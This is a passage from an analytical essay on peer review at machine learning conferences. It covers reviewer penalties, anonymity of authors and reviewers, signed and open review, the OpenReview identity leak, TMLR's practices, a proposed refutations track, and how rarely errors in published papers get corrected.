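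For 2026, CVPR widened its definition of irresponsible reviews to include those with demonstrable factual errors about a paper's methods or results that suggest superficial reading. This comes closer to penalizing unchecked mathematics, because a reviewer who praises a false theorem has made a factual error about the results. But the chairs would learn of that error only if somebody else found the flaw, while authors will quickly dispute a flaw that a reviewer reports wrongly. Like Welty's coin challenges, the rule could therefore make unsure reviewers less willing to question a proof, although CVPR exempts honest technical disagreements and missed minor details.

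Reviewers at EMNLP 2025 could appeal to ACL's publication ethics committee. Several authors asked for penalties to be reversed, but the program chairs let them stand. The chairs replied that they had reached the decisions after two months of discussion with that committee and others. They conceded that the policy could have been worded more clearly, since it never used the term "desk rejection".

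ICML's 2026 rules leave investigations to the program chairs, the integrity chair or an oversight committee. After announcing the LLM penalties, the chairs corrected one figure in their post and thanked the reviewers who had written to accept responsibility. Neither ICML nor CVPR appears to have published how many reviewers appealed in 2026 or how many of those appeals succeeded.

Some penalties can follow reviewers to other conferences. CVPR 2025's program chairs planned to give the program chairs of related conferences a named record of each reviewer's lateness and ratings, and CVPR repeated the plan for 2026. Under its *Peer-review Ethics*, ICML collects the names of people who break its ethics rules and may share them with other conferences and journals on request. These records resemble the lasting record that Kim and colleagues propose, except that other researchers cannot see them.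 CVPR's 2025 announcement describes no way for reviewers to inspect or correct their records. Since a single area chair's rating is mostly noise, a conference that receives such a record should give little weight to one bad mark.

NeurIPS is also scrutinizing area chairs in a 2026 pilot. It withholds the reviews of an area chair's own papers until the chair has finished their assigned reports, and it threatens sanctions including rejection and a ban from future service. Senior area chairs act as mentors during the pilot.

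### Testing reviewers instead of rating reviews

The penalties for abandoned reviews would be severe enough to make reviewers check proofs if conferences could tell who had done so. An area chair could ask a few reviewers, chosen at random, to explain a particular step of the proof. Suppose that one review in 20 leads to such a question and that reading the proof takes three hours. A reviewer who skips the proof saves three hours but has a 5% chance of being caught, so a penalty worth more than 60 hours of work would deter skipping it. Losing a paper that took months to write is a much larger penalty than that.

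At ICML 2026, questioning one review in 20 would have meant about 4,500 questions, or between two and three per area chair. Area chairs would have to recognize a good answer, and a reviewer could get one from an LLM in seconds. A short video call would make it harder to use an LLM, but would take more of the area chair's time. Conferences would also have to excuse reviewers who had admitted, through a low confidence score, that they did not check the mathematics, because otherwise the honest reviewers would be punished first.

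## Should authors and reviewers be anonymous to each other?

When reviewers can see who wrote a paper, they tend to favour well-known authors. Naming the reviewers has made reviews at medical journals slightly better and noticeably more lenient. In the one trial that counted how many planted flaws reviewers found, neither hiding authors' names nor naming reviewers helped them find more.

People who want to drop double-blind review may mean either of two independent changes. A conference could show reviewers the authors' names, which is single-blind review and the usual practice in biology and medicine. It could also reveal the reviewers' names, either publicly in signed reviews or only to the authors.

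The evidence on these changes concerns either bias or accuracy. Reviewers are biased if they score the same paper differently depending on who wrote it, and accurate if their verdicts match the quality of the work, including whether its proofs are right. Researchers have mostly studied bias, because hiding a name is much easier than establishing which papers are correct.

### The case for showing authors' names

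Single-blind review would do little to make authors more careful, except at conferences that keep rejected papers private. Its supporters argue that authors take more care when their reputations are at stake, but publication already reveals authors' names, and ICLR also reveals who wrote rejected papers. Where rejected papers stay private, an author under double-blind review can submit a careless proof and, if the paper is rejected, the reviewers never learn whose it was.

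Hiding names also takes work, because authors have to remove their names from the paper and its code and describe their own earlier results as if they were someone else's. Reviewers may fail to notice that they have a conflict of interest. The American Economic Association gave up double-blind review in 2011 partly for this reason, and partly because it found anonymity hard to maintain.

The strongest argument against author anonymity is that preprints, which authors post publicly before or during review, already reveal many authors' identities. In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched arXiv, the main preprint site, for 13,726 ICLR 2026 papers. Authors had posted 38% before reviewing began and another 13% before the decisions.

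### How much do preprints reveal?

A preprint reveals its authors only to reviewers who see it. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) anonymously polled reviewers at ICML 2021 and at EC 2021, a smaller conference on economics and computation, on whether they had deliberately searched online for any of their assigned papers. At ICML, 269 of 753 respondents (36%) said yes, as did 41 of 97 (42%) at EC. Only 16% of ICML's reviewers answered, and those who had searched may have been less willing to reply. If none of the non-respondents had searched, the share of ICML reviewers who did would be 6%.

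ICML also required reviewers to say whether they had seen each assigned paper outside reviewing. For papers with a preprint, 8.4% of the answers were yes. Since 36% of submissions had a preprint, reviewers had already seen the paper in only about 3% of all assignments. Rastogi and colleagues also cite a 2018 study of three other double-blind conferences, in which reviewers guessed who the authors were in 14% to 30% of reviews and usually got at least one right. So anonymity sometimes fails, but most reviewers probably don't know whose paper they are reading.

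The leak of identities through preprints favours authors who are already prominent. At ICML 2021, researchers at higher-ranked institutions were more likely to post preprints. Reviewers had also seen 10.9% of the preprints from institutions in the top ten ranks, compared with 7.2% of the others.

Conferences could ban preprints during review, but this would delay the spread of new results, and a short ban would miss many preprints. At the time, ACL barred authors from posting preprints from a month before the deadline. At ICML 2021, such a rule would have affected about half of the preprints, and reviewers were as likely to have seen the other half as the affected ones. Rastogi and colleagues suggest a milder rule, under which authors would give the submitted version a different title and a reworded abstract. Russo (2021), in *Some Ethical Issues in the Review Process of Machine Learning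 Conferences*, favours letting authors post preprints anonymously.

### Bias towards well-known authors

The best experiment on hiding authors' names from reviewers took place at WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining that had always used single-blind review. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) randomly divided the reviewers into two groups of 121. One group saw the authors' names and affiliations when bidding for papers and reviewing them, and the other did not. Nearly all of the 500 papers received two reviews from each group.

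Tomkins and colleagues used the scores from reviewers who could not see the authors' names as a measure of each paper's quality. They then estimated how the authors' identity changed the odds of a favourable verdict from a reviewer who could see the names. The last column of the table applies their estimates to a paper that would otherwise have a 25% chance of a favourable verdict.

| At least one author | Share of papers | Odds multiplied by | Equivalent gain in quality (standard deviations) | 25% chance becomes |
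|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook | 18% | 2.10 | 0.92 | 41% |
| Is famous (at least 100 papers, three of them at WSDM) | 16% | 1.63 | 0.61 | 35% |
| Works at a top-50 university | 27% | 1.58 | 0.57 | 34% |

Papers with a female author did somewhat worse when reviewers saw names, but the difference could be due to chance. Reviewers who saw names also bid for about a fifth fewer papers, and they favoured papers from top universities and companies. Fewer bids make it harder to match a paper with someone who can follow its proofs.

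*On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) shows that this method can detect bias where none exists. The scores of two reviewers who could not see names had a correlation of only 0.38, so the scores measured quality poorly. If famous authors write better papers, some of the quality that the scores missed will look like an effect of fame. However, the PDFs carried no names in either group, which Tomkins and colleagues think may have weakened the effect. WSDM switched to double-blind review the following year.

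ICLR made the same switch in 2018. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy, 2021) analysed 5,027 ICLR papers and sorted them by how often other researchers had cited the authors' earlier work. The top third received lower scores in 2018 than in 2017, while the scores of the rest barely changed. There was no similar drop between 2018 and 2019, when both conferences were double-blind. The switch had no significant effect on which papers ICLR accepted, probably because most of the papers that lost points were well above the threshold. A simpler analysis, which assumed that scores rise steadily with prestige, found no significant effect on scores either.

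Two studies from 2026 use preprints to compare papers whose authors reviewers could identify with papers whose authors they probably couldn't. Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, examined 10,416 ICLR papers from 2019 to 2025 with average scores close to the acceptance threshold. Among papers with the same scores, ICLR accepted those without an author at a top-25 computer science institution slightly less often. The gap was 3.4 percentage points when a preprint had appeared before the decision and 0.2 points when it had not. Across all borderline papers, the gap was about one point from 2019 to 2025, which did not pass their strictest statistical test, and 2.8 points at ICLR 2026, which did. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) had found a similar advantage at ICLR 2020, mostly for papers from Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell.

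Zhao and colleagues looked at ratings instead of decisions. At ICLR 2026, where papers were rated from 0 to 10, ratings rose with the prestige of the authors' institutions. Each step up a ten-step prestige scale added 0.071 points for papers with an early preprint and 0.050 points for papers without one. The difference adds up to about 0.19 points between the top and bottom steps. About 70% of the relationship therefore remains when reviewers probably don't know the authors, and that part could be explained by stronger institutions writing better papers.

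Both studies have a weakness because authors choose whether to post a preprint, and researchers at famous institutions may choose differently from others. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by asking five LLMs to rate the same 600 papers with different descriptions of the author. Four of the models gave scores 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when the author was described as a famous researcher. This isolates the effect of the author's fame, but only on ratings by LLMs.

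Some researchers consider a bias of three or four percentage points too small to matter, given how much decisions depend on which reviewers a paper gets. An author who submits 20 borderline papers with preprints would lose, on average, less than one acceptance to a gap of 3.4 points. But luck with reviewers tends to even out over a career, while bias keeps favouring the same people. Bias may also discourage outsiders from submitting. *Double-Anonymous Review for Robotics* (2024) summarizes a comparison of conferences in which newcomers were about twice as common under double-blind review. The difference was largest for experienced researchers from other communities and absent for people new to research.

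### Does hiding names make decisions more accurate?

Removing a bias should make decisions more accurate, unless the bias carries useful information. A reviewer with little time might reasonably give more credit to a group with a good record.

Sun and colleagues used citations to test how accurate reviewers were. Papers that ICLR rejected in 2017, when reviewers could see authors' names, collected more citations over two years than papers it rejected in 2018, when they could not. This suggests that the 2018 reviewers were better at picking out weak papers. Sun and colleagues note another possible explanation. Novel work may have fared worse without a famous name attached, and it often takes longer to attract citations. Reviewers of the same paper also disagreed more in 2018, perhaps because they could no longer all rely on the authors' reputation. Reviewers who agree more are therefore not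 always more accurate.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that papers without an author at a top institution received fewer citations than others with the same scores, both among accepted papers and among rejected ones. This suggests that area chairs did not hold little-known authors to a higher standard, since papers that met such a standard should have been cited unusually often. Area chairs who recognized the authors may have been using names as an accurate hint about quality. But well-known researchers may also attract more citations for equally good work, and the adjustment that Ibrahim and colleagues made for this may not remove the whole effect.

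In *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016) pooled randomized trials in which medical journals hid authors' names from reviewers. They found no effect on the quality of reviews or the rate of rejection.

The Adam paper has thousands of citations even though it contains a false theorem, so citation counts don't show whether a paper's mathematics is correct. None of these studies therefore shows whether reviewers let more errors through when they know who the authors are.

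### Trials of signed reviews

Signing reviews would give reviewers a reputation to protect and let them take credit for good work. Trish Groves makes this case in *Is open peer review the fairest system?* (2010), drawing on experience at the BMJ, a medical journal that began naming its reviewers to authors in 1999. Only a handful of reviewers a year gave the policy as their reason for declining to review, and the journal had heard of no serious harm from it.

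The BMJ adopted the policy after a randomized trial, and three trials are especially informative.

| Trial | What the journal varied | Quality of reviews | Willingness to review | Time and verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMJ, 1999 | Whether authors would learn the reviewer's name | No important difference | 35% declined if named, 23% if anonymous | No important difference |
| *British Journal of Psychiatry*, 2000 | Whether reviewers who had agreed to sign did so | 5.5% higher if signed | 77 of 322 refused to sign | Signed reviews took longer, were more courteous and favoured publication more often |
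| BMJ, 2010 | Whether the journal might also post the signed review on its website | No important difference | 55% of those approached declined | About 25 minutes longer |

ASAPbio, an organization that promotes openness in biology publishing, summarizes both BMJ trials, and *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports*, a study of reviews at biomedical journals, gives the psychiatry figures. In the later BMJ trial, by van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans, the journal approached reviewers before telling them which group their paper was in, so we cannot tell how many refused because their reviews might be published and how many because they did not want to take part in a study. Reviewers in both groups already signed their reviews to authors, so the trial tested the effect of publishing reviews, not of removing reviewers' anonymity.

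Bruce and colleagues pooled seven trials and estimate that signing reviews raises their quality by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move an average review to about the 56th percentile. Signing also cuts the odds that a reviewer recommends rejection by 44%. If anonymous reviewers would recommend rejecting half of a journal's papers, reviewers who signed would recommend rejecting about 36%.

Politeness could account for some of the gain in quality, because raters give credit for constructive comments. One hint that signed reviews also involve closer reading is that they scored significantly higher on a question about methodology, both at the psychiatry journal and in the *Retrospective analysis*, which compared two biomedical journals, one with signed reviews and one without. But those two biomedical journals covered different fields, and editors cannot easily tell whether a reviewer's comments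 on methods are complete.

By contrast, adding a statistician to the reviewers improved the final manuscripts by 0.58 standard deviations in the two trials that tested it. The results use different scales and aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that finding a reviewer with the right skills matters more than publishing the reviewer's name.

### Who would suffer from signing?

Lenient reviews are a problem if reviewers are afraid to be honest. Karim Khan, the editor of another journal in the BMJ's group, argued against Groves that a junior reviewer may be lenient with a senior author to win favour or avoid retaliation. *The limitations to our understanding of peer review* lists possible forms of retaliation, such as rejecting a later grant proposal or sabotaging a collaboration. Retaliation is hard to prove, so the absence of complaints at the BMJ is weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

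Many reviewers at machine learning conferences are doctoral students who will soon need jobs, references and collaborators. Someone whose proof they fault may be on the hiring committee. Medical journals' reviewers are usually further along in their careers, so the BMJ's experience may not apply to these conferences.

Conferences hide reviewers' names, but some reviewers still fear being identified. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (Rao, Payan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 2,385 researchers, found that a third of reviewers worry about someone uncovering their identity when conferences publish reviews. The worry had no clear link to seniority, although students have more to lose if they are identified.

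Signing could also be voluntary, but then the reviewers most likely to sign would be those with flattering reviews or secure jobs.

### The OpenReview leak

On November 27, 2025, ICLR's organizers learned of a bug in OpenReview that exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed it within about an hour, but someone had already copied the details of more than 10,000 ICLR submissions, 45% of the total by ICLR's count. The list was circulating, and the next morning the organizers found that a user had posted public comments naming the reviewers of 600 papers.

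The organizers saw signs that some authors and reviewers were trying to collude. Third parties had also harassed, intimidated and tried to bribe several reviewers. Because someone may have used the bug as early as November 11, the organizers could not tell which reviewers had changed their scores honestly.

The organizers froze the discussions, restored every review and score to its state before the discussion period, and gave each paper a new area chair, because starting again with new reviewers would have created too much work. The new area chairs had to judge from the existing exchanges how each discussion would have ended, and were given extra time to do it. ICLR reports in its retrospective that acceptances followed reviewers' opinions in much the same way as in earlier years. This suggests that the area chairs were consistent, but doesn't show that they were right about any particular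 paper. A reviewer who had raised a score because the authors repaired a proof, or lowered it after finding an error, had to rely on the new area chair to notice the repair or the error.

Other conferences suffered less. ACL Rolling Review (2025) described the effect on its reviews as very minor because nearly all of them were already finished. ACL threatened rejection and multi-year bans for anyone who used the leaked names.

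The leak shows that some people will pressure reviewers whose names they know while a decision is pending. It is weaker evidence against signing in general, because a conference could release names only after the decisions, when scores can no longer change, and only if the reviewers agree. It also provides little evidence about whether signing improves reviews, since these reviewers believed they were anonymous when they wrote theirs.

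Anonymity may become harder to guarantee even without a bug. *ECHO* (2026) warns that the text of reviews can contain clues to who wrote them.

### Would reviewers check more mathematics?

The most direct evidence comes from another BMJ experiment, published in 1998 by Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn. They took a paper that the journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. Some reviewers saw the authors' names and others did not, and the journal asked some in each group to sign their reviews. The table shows the average number of weaknesses reviewers mentioned.

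| | Signed | Unsigned |
|---|---|---|
| Authors hidden | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Authors shown | 1.8 | 1.9 |

The differences are small enough to be due to chance. Reviewers in every group missed about three quarters of the weaknesses. The paper was medical, so the experiment tested whether reviewers noticed faults in a study's design and analysis, which takes less time than following thirty pages of proofs.

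ICLR reviewers have missed mathematical errors both with and without author anonymity. The conference accepted the Adam paper, which contained a false theorem, when reviewers could see authors' names. The paper refuting that theorem also contained an invalid step, and ICLR accepted it in its first double-blind year. Two papers cannot settle whether anonymity helps reviewers catch errors.

Seeing names may also lead reviewers to check less. A reviewer who trusts the authors expects to find nothing wrong, which lowers the benefit of checking in the volunteer's dilemma described earlier. Reviewers might then concentrate on proofs by unknown authors. This would be efficient if well-known authors made fewer mathematical mistakes, but nobody seems to have measured whether they do. At WSDM, reviews averaged 2,073 characters when reviewers saw names and 2,061 when they did not, so there is no sign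 of a difference in overall effort.

Signing reviews gives reviewers a stronger reason to check proofs, but only if someone later exposes the errors they miss. Suppose one proof in ten is broken and readers publicly expose one in 20 of the broken ones. A named reviewer who skips a proof then has a 0.5% chance of embarrassment. Even if a three-hour check were certain to find the error, it would be worthwhile only if the reviewer dreaded that embarrassment more than 600 hours of work. A reviewer whose miss is exposed can also point out that three colleagues missed the same error.

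A narrower kind of signature might work better. A conference could invite one reviewer of each accepted paper to sign a statement that they had checked a particular proof, and print it with the paper. The reviewer would get public credit for work that nobody sees now, and would have more to lose if the proof was wrong. The risk of retaliation would be low, because the statement would appear only with accepted papers and would support the authors' claims. Readers would also learn which proofs nobody had vouched for. Reviewers might sign without checking, particularly as a favour to friends, so the conference would have to choose the signers itself and hide the authors' names from them until they had signed.

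## Would open and continuous public review catch more errors?

Readers have found errors that official reviewers missed, but outsiders comment on few papers and gain little by doing so. In the one published comparison, reviews at a fully open machine learning conference contained fewer false statements than reviews at a partly open one. Nobody appears to have tested whether public review leads people to read more proofs.

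### Where reviewing happens in public

| Venue | What anyone can read | What a paper needs for publication |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | Every submission and its reviews, starting during the review period | A favourable decision on correctness and importance |
| NeurIPS | Accepted papers and their reviews, plus rejected ones if the authors agree | The same |
| TMLR | Every submission that goes to reviewers, and the reviews once all are in | Evidence for its claims and some interested readers |
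| F1000Research | Every paper, followed by signed reviews | Basic checks by the editors |
| eLife | Every paper the journal reviews, with the reviews and the editors' assessment | Editors who think it worth reviewing |

F1000Research and eLife publish mainly biology and medicine. F1000Research posts papers before inviting reviewers and publishes the reviewers' names. Research funders such as the Wellcome Trust have used its system for their own outlets. Bibliographic databases list its articles only after enough reviewers approve them, so reviewers still control one of the benefits authors want from publication.

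eLife used to accept and reject papers like other journals. As Lorig (2026), in *Publishing Without Journals*, recounts, it gave that up in 2022–2023 and now publishes every paper it reviews. The change later cost eLife its impact factor, the citation average by which many universities rank journals. Clarivate, the company that calculates impact factors, objected that eLife publishes papers whatever their reviewers conclude.

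### LeCun's market of reviewers

In machine learning, the idea of publishing papers before they are reviewed is older than ICLR. In a 2009 pamphlet, *A New Publishing Model in Computer Science*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun proposed that authors post papers in a public repository as soon as they think them ready. Any person or group could then become a "Reviewing Entity" and review any paper it chose. Several entities could endorse the same paper, and authors could formally ask one entity at a time for a review.

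Under LeCun's proposal, reviewing entities would publish their reviews, which other researchers could cite. Readers would rate the reviews, and reviewers could list the resulting "karma" score on their CVs. Authors who revised a paper because of a review would cite that review. LeCun compared the system to a stock exchange, since the entities would compete to spot good papers early, as investors do with shares.

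Like the reviewer impact score described earlier, karma would partly depend on the success of the papers reviewed, whether or not they were correct. LeCun argued that researchers with competing methods would examine any paper that became popular and point out its flaws.

LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, another deep learning researcher, created ICLR in 2012, according to KDnuggets' *The ICLR Experiment* (2016). Its 2013 meeting was the pilot for OpenReview. OpenReview's developers borrowed LeCun's term and designed the website so that many entities could review the same paper under different rules (Soergel, Saunders and McCallum, *Open Scholarship and Peer Review*, 2013). ICLR adopted public reviews and comments but not the market, and it still has one committee, one deadline and one decision per paper.

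### A journal that asks whether the claims hold

*Future Publication Models @ NIPS* summarizes a discussion of publishing at NeurIPS where LeCun presented his plan and another participant suggested reviewing papers only for correctness. TMLR, a journal that takes submissions all year, comes close to doing this.

Under TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, a paper must above all support its claims with accurate and convincing evidence. It must also interest some of the journal's readers and, under a change TMLR announced in August 2026, explain its findings clearly. Reviewers may not reject a paper for lacking novelty or impact. If the evidence falls short, authors can add evidence or narrow the claim, so an author with a doubtful proof can restrict the theorem to the cases the proof covers.

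TMLR also asks reviewers to explain favorable judgments. Its review form asks whether the evidence supports the claims, yes or no, with an explanation for either answer, whereas ICML asks for reasons only for low soundness ratings. A reviewer can still write a vague explanation, but the action editor (TMLR's equivalent of an area chair) can see that it is vague.

TMLR reviewers also have more time. By default, TMLR assigns each reviewer at most six papers a year, about as many as ICML assigns in four weeks, and reviewers may decline a paper while they are still reviewing another. They have two weeks if the main text is 12 pages or shorter and four weeks if it is longer. But appendices don't count, so reviewers have two weeks for a 12-page paper with 40 pages of proofs in the appendix.

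TMLR seems to have had enough reviewers for open, continuous review, at least at first. *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) lists 2,026 reviewers and about 150 submissions a month. At three reviews per submission, each reviewer would write an average of 2.7 reviews a year. Submissions have since grown quickly, and in June 2026 the journal introduced annual submission quotas for authors, doubled for those who review or edit.

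These advantages have not led to papers with visibly fewer errors. Bianchi and colleagues' checker flagged slightly more mistakes per paper at TMLR than at ICLR or NeurIPS, although TMLR's papers can be longer. In July 2026, TMLR began adding an AI review of soundness to each submission's human reviews.

### Are public reviews better?

In August 2025, ICLR's program chairs emailed the survey by Rao and colleagues to that year's authors, reviewers, chairs and organizers. Of the respondents, 89% wanted conferences to publish the reviews of at least the accepted papers, and 84% wanted to allow public comments at some stage. Only 27% wanted conferences to release all rejected papers.

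About half of respondents (48%) said they feel more motivated to write a good review when a conference might publish it, and 15% disagreed. Most (80%) said openness does not change how critical they are, while 12% said they are more critical at open conferences and 6% said they are less critical. Some in the last group want to avoid a public fight with the authors.

About 11% of ICLR's reviewers and perhaps 6% of its authors replied to the survey, and all of them had chosen to take part in a conference that reviews in public. The results therefore probably overstate support for openness. Respondents also reported their own effort, which they have reason to overstate.

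Rao and colleagues compared reviews from ICLR 2023, where anyone could read every review, with reviews from NeurIPS 2022, which released them only after the decisions and mostly for accepted papers. Both conferences finished reviewing before ChatGPT came out, so people almost certainly wrote the reviews. The researchers randomly picked one review of each accepted paper, 4,244 in all, and had GPT-5 score them.

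| Measure | ICLR 2023 | NeurIPS 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness: share of the review's factual statements about the paper that are true | 87.6% | 81.1% |
| Completeness: share of the paper's claims that the review mentions | 48.5% | 46.2% |
| Substantiation: share of criticisms with supporting detail | 87.1% | 88.2% |
| Reviews with at least one false statement | 61% | 78% |

The gap in substantiation could be due to chance, but the gaps in correctness and completeness are too large for that. The average NeurIPS review contained about 1.7 false statements, compared with 1.2 at ICLR.

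Rao and colleagues point out that the gap in correctness may be partly due to ICLR's longer discussion period. GPT-5 saw only the final version of each paper, so a true complaint about a missing experiment would look false if the authors had later added the experiment. To correct for this, the researchers also gave GPT-5 the authors' responses. ICLR's discussion lasted about six weeks and NeurIPS's two, so ICLR's authors had more time to record their changes, which may have made more complaints about their papers count as true. The two conferences also differ in many ways besides openness.

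A review's correctness and completeness don't show whether the reviewer checked the mathematics. A reviewer who wrote that the authors prove their method converges would have made a true statement about the paper and mentioned one of its claims, even if the proof was broken.

### How many outsiders comment?

ICLR 2013 had 67 submissions. Participants posted 20 comments on papers they had neither written nor reviewed, and nine papers received comments from people with no connection to the conference. One of these outsiders reported an important bug in a proof, and the authors revised the paper. Soergel and colleagues also report that very few comments arrived after the decisions.

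Nobody appears to have published a later count of outside comments at ICLR, although the comments are public. The survey suggests that these comments have become less useful. In 2013 about 60% of respondents said that comments from people other than the reviewers had helped them improve a paper, compared with about 30% of authors in 2025. Part of the reason may be that ICLR has grown too large for anyone to skim every paper, from 67 papers in 2013 to 19,525 submissions in 2026.

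Biology has better data on how often preprints receive public comments. Lorig cites a study of every preprint posted in 2020 on bioRxiv and medRxiv, the main preprint sites for biology and medicine. About 7% received any comment within roughly seven months, and most of the comments were criticisms, corrections or suggestions of the kind that reviewers make.

Lorig, an applied mathematician, wants to replace journals with an open archive where verified researchers comment and vote on papers. He calls low participation the strongest objection to his plan. His remedies include making comments citable and having a small rotating group of editors request a minimum number of reviews for every paper. The second remedy would bring back invited reviewers, but the editors could not block publication.

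### What does a volunteer gain?

A reader who tries to extend a theorem or run someone's code may find an error without looking for one. By then most of the work is done, and the reader only has to write up the problem and deal with the authors' reply. A public comment page makes errors easier to report, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to check a proof they weren't going to use.

Researchers who find an error may be reluctant to report it publicly. In Rao and colleagues' survey, 24% of respondents were comfortable commenting on other people's papers under their own names, 44% would comment only anonymously, and 32% were not comfortable doing either. Those who comment anonymously receive no credit, and readers cannot tell whether they are rivals.

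*Position*, the paper by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues that proposes a conference track for refutations, contains several examples of how little critics gain:

- A researcher found that the authors of a new training method had compared it with a badly tuned version of the standard one. The researcher never wrote this up beyond posts on Twitter, saying that the research community would not value a publication about it.
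- The online journal *Distill* published a critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model. The critique has 2% as many citations as the original.
- Schaeffer posted a comment on an ICLR 2025 submission, arguing that it suppressed contrary evidence. The area chair rejected the paper, but the conference overruled the area chair and selected the paper for a spotlight, a distinction for the better accepted papers.

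These are the critics' own accounts, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that each probably has two sides. They also acknowledge relying on anecdotes because almost nobody has studied criticism after publication.

Critics can gain a lot of recognition by refuting a famous result. The paper that disproved Adam's convergence theorem, which also offered a new method, won a best paper award at ICLR. A reader who finds the same kind of error in a paper with ten citations, and has no new method to offer, has little to publish.

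### A conference track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues want NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each to run a "Refutations and Critiques" track, which would review and publish papers that challenge earlier ones. They argue that conferences cannot correct their own records because they have no permanent editors who can remove a flawed paper or attach a correction to it. After acceptance, only the authors can withdraw a paper, and they rarely do.

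They consider it impractical to prevent errors by reforming pre-publication review, since reviewers lack rewards, time and often expertise. In their experience, finding a deep flaw and proving that it matters takes much longer than the few weeks reviewers have, while a refuter could spend a year on one paper.

Under the proposal, reviewers would judge a refutation on whether it is rigorous, how much the criticized claim matters and whether it corrects the record constructively. They would reject complaints about minor details. The criticized authors would have a chance to respond, and the conference would link each refutation to the original paper. Schaeffer and colleagues compare the proposal with the separate track that NeurIPS created in 2021 for datasets and benchmarks, which its main track also did not reward enough.

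They answer three objections:

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Important refutations already get into the main tracks | Some do, and one won a NeurIPS award, but reviewers are often indifferent to the criticized work or connected with its authors |
| The track would attract petty or hostile submissions | Its criteria exclude them, and the criticized authors can reply |
| Refutations can be wrong too | Reviewers should apply strict standards, perhaps over several rounds, and involve the original authors |

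The problem raised in the third objection has already happened once. Researchers who attacked a defence against adversarial examples claimed that it gave no protection, then found errors in their own experiments and revised the claim.

The proposed track would suit a false main theorem in an influential paper. But it would exclude most of the mathematical mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues found, such as a missing absolute value or an unstated assumption, because correcting them does not change what the field believes. A short note attached to the paper would be enough for these.

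As of late 2026, no major conference appears to have adopted the track that Schaeffer and colleagues proposed. The closest is the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, a long-running programme for repeating published experiments, which NeurIPS 2026 made an official track. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes this as an experiment and limits presentations to the conference's Sydney site. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* acknowledges that researchers get little credit for such studies because they propose nothing new. Schaeffer and colleagues wanted a broader track, since a result can be reproducible and still rest on an unrealistic assumption.

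### Do errors get corrected in time?

Supporters of open review expect errors in a permanent public record to be corrected as readers find them. LeCun called it practically certain that papers which attract interest will receive proper scrutiny. The cases below, mostly from Schaeffer and colleagues, suggest that readers find the errors in prominent papers, but that the papers themselves often aren't corrected.

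| Paper | Fault | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A submission to ICLR 2013 | A bug in a proof | An outsider reported it on OpenReview, and the authors revised the paper |
| "Doc2Vec" (2014), with nearly 14,000 citations | One of its two authors later said that the other's results could not be reproduced | The evidence stayed scattered across the internet until two researchers collected it in 2023 |
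| "Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" (2020), from OpenAI | A formula that the authors gave as exact is only an upper limit | Others corrected the formula, but apparently nobody has re-examined the original results |
| "Privacy for Free" (2022), an ICML Outstanding Paper | A proof assumes more than it proves | Other researchers published a critique the same year |

OpenAI's formula concerns a simple way to improve a language model's answers, which is to generate *n* answers and keep the one that scores highest. Researchers want to know how far this shifts the model from its usual behaviour. They measure the shift by the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The 2020 paper gave it as

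log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

With four answers, the formula gives 1.39 − 0.75 = 0.64. But if a model always gives the same answer, choosing the best of four changes nothing, so the true divergence is zero and the formula is wrong. The formula is exact only when the model never repeats an answer and no two answers tie. It is a good approximation for long answers, which seldom repeat, but a poor one when a model has only a few likely replies.

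A reader could have found this counterexample in minutes, yet several later studies used the formula to investigate what happens when models are trained too hard to maximize a score. Schaeffer and colleagues do not know whether the correction changes any of those results.

Most venues give authors only drastic or obscure ways to correct a mistake. *Visible, Trackable, Forkable* (2026) describes a choice between a retraction, which removes the paper from the record, and an erratum, which later researchers may never notice. Since admitting an error can damage a career, some authors will prefer to say nothing.

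Notices may also leave out what readers need to know. In an example from *Beyond Imitation* (2026), authors withdrew a paper because of a flaw in one lemma, but their notice did not describe the flaw. Someone who had used a different lemma from the paper would have to work out whether the flaw affected it too.

TMLR has a better procedure for handling errors in published papers. Its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* allow the editors to retract a paper for an honest error, even if its authors object. The editors can also approve a correction, which the authors describe in a final section headed "Post-Publication Changes". Old versions stay online, and the editors post a public comment explaining what changed. The journal treats published papers as final and allows such changes only in exceptional cases, so it is unlikely to handle small errors this way. Still, a conference could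 copy the procedure if it appointed a few permanent editors.

### Famous papers and ignored ones

All the papers in the table except the first were prominent. Readers concentrate on such papers, which is partly efficient. If checking is scarce, it should go to results that other people build on, because an error in a paper nobody uses does little harm.

But Lorig warns that readers favour famous authors and fashionable topics, and that public votes would strengthen this tendency. In open commentary, readers usually know who wrote a paper, so the bias that double-blind review reduces could return. LeCun considered this the main objection to his own plan. He replied that in physics and mathematics, where authors normally post papers before review, good ideas from unknown authors do come to light. But these successes don't show how many good papers went unnoticed.

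For mathematical errors, papers with some readers but not many matter most. Ten researchers might rely on a lemma in a little-known paper, each assuming that the reviewers or one of the others checked it. In the volunteer's dilemma, each reader becomes more likely to leave the checking to someone else as the audience grows.

### The cost of a public rejection

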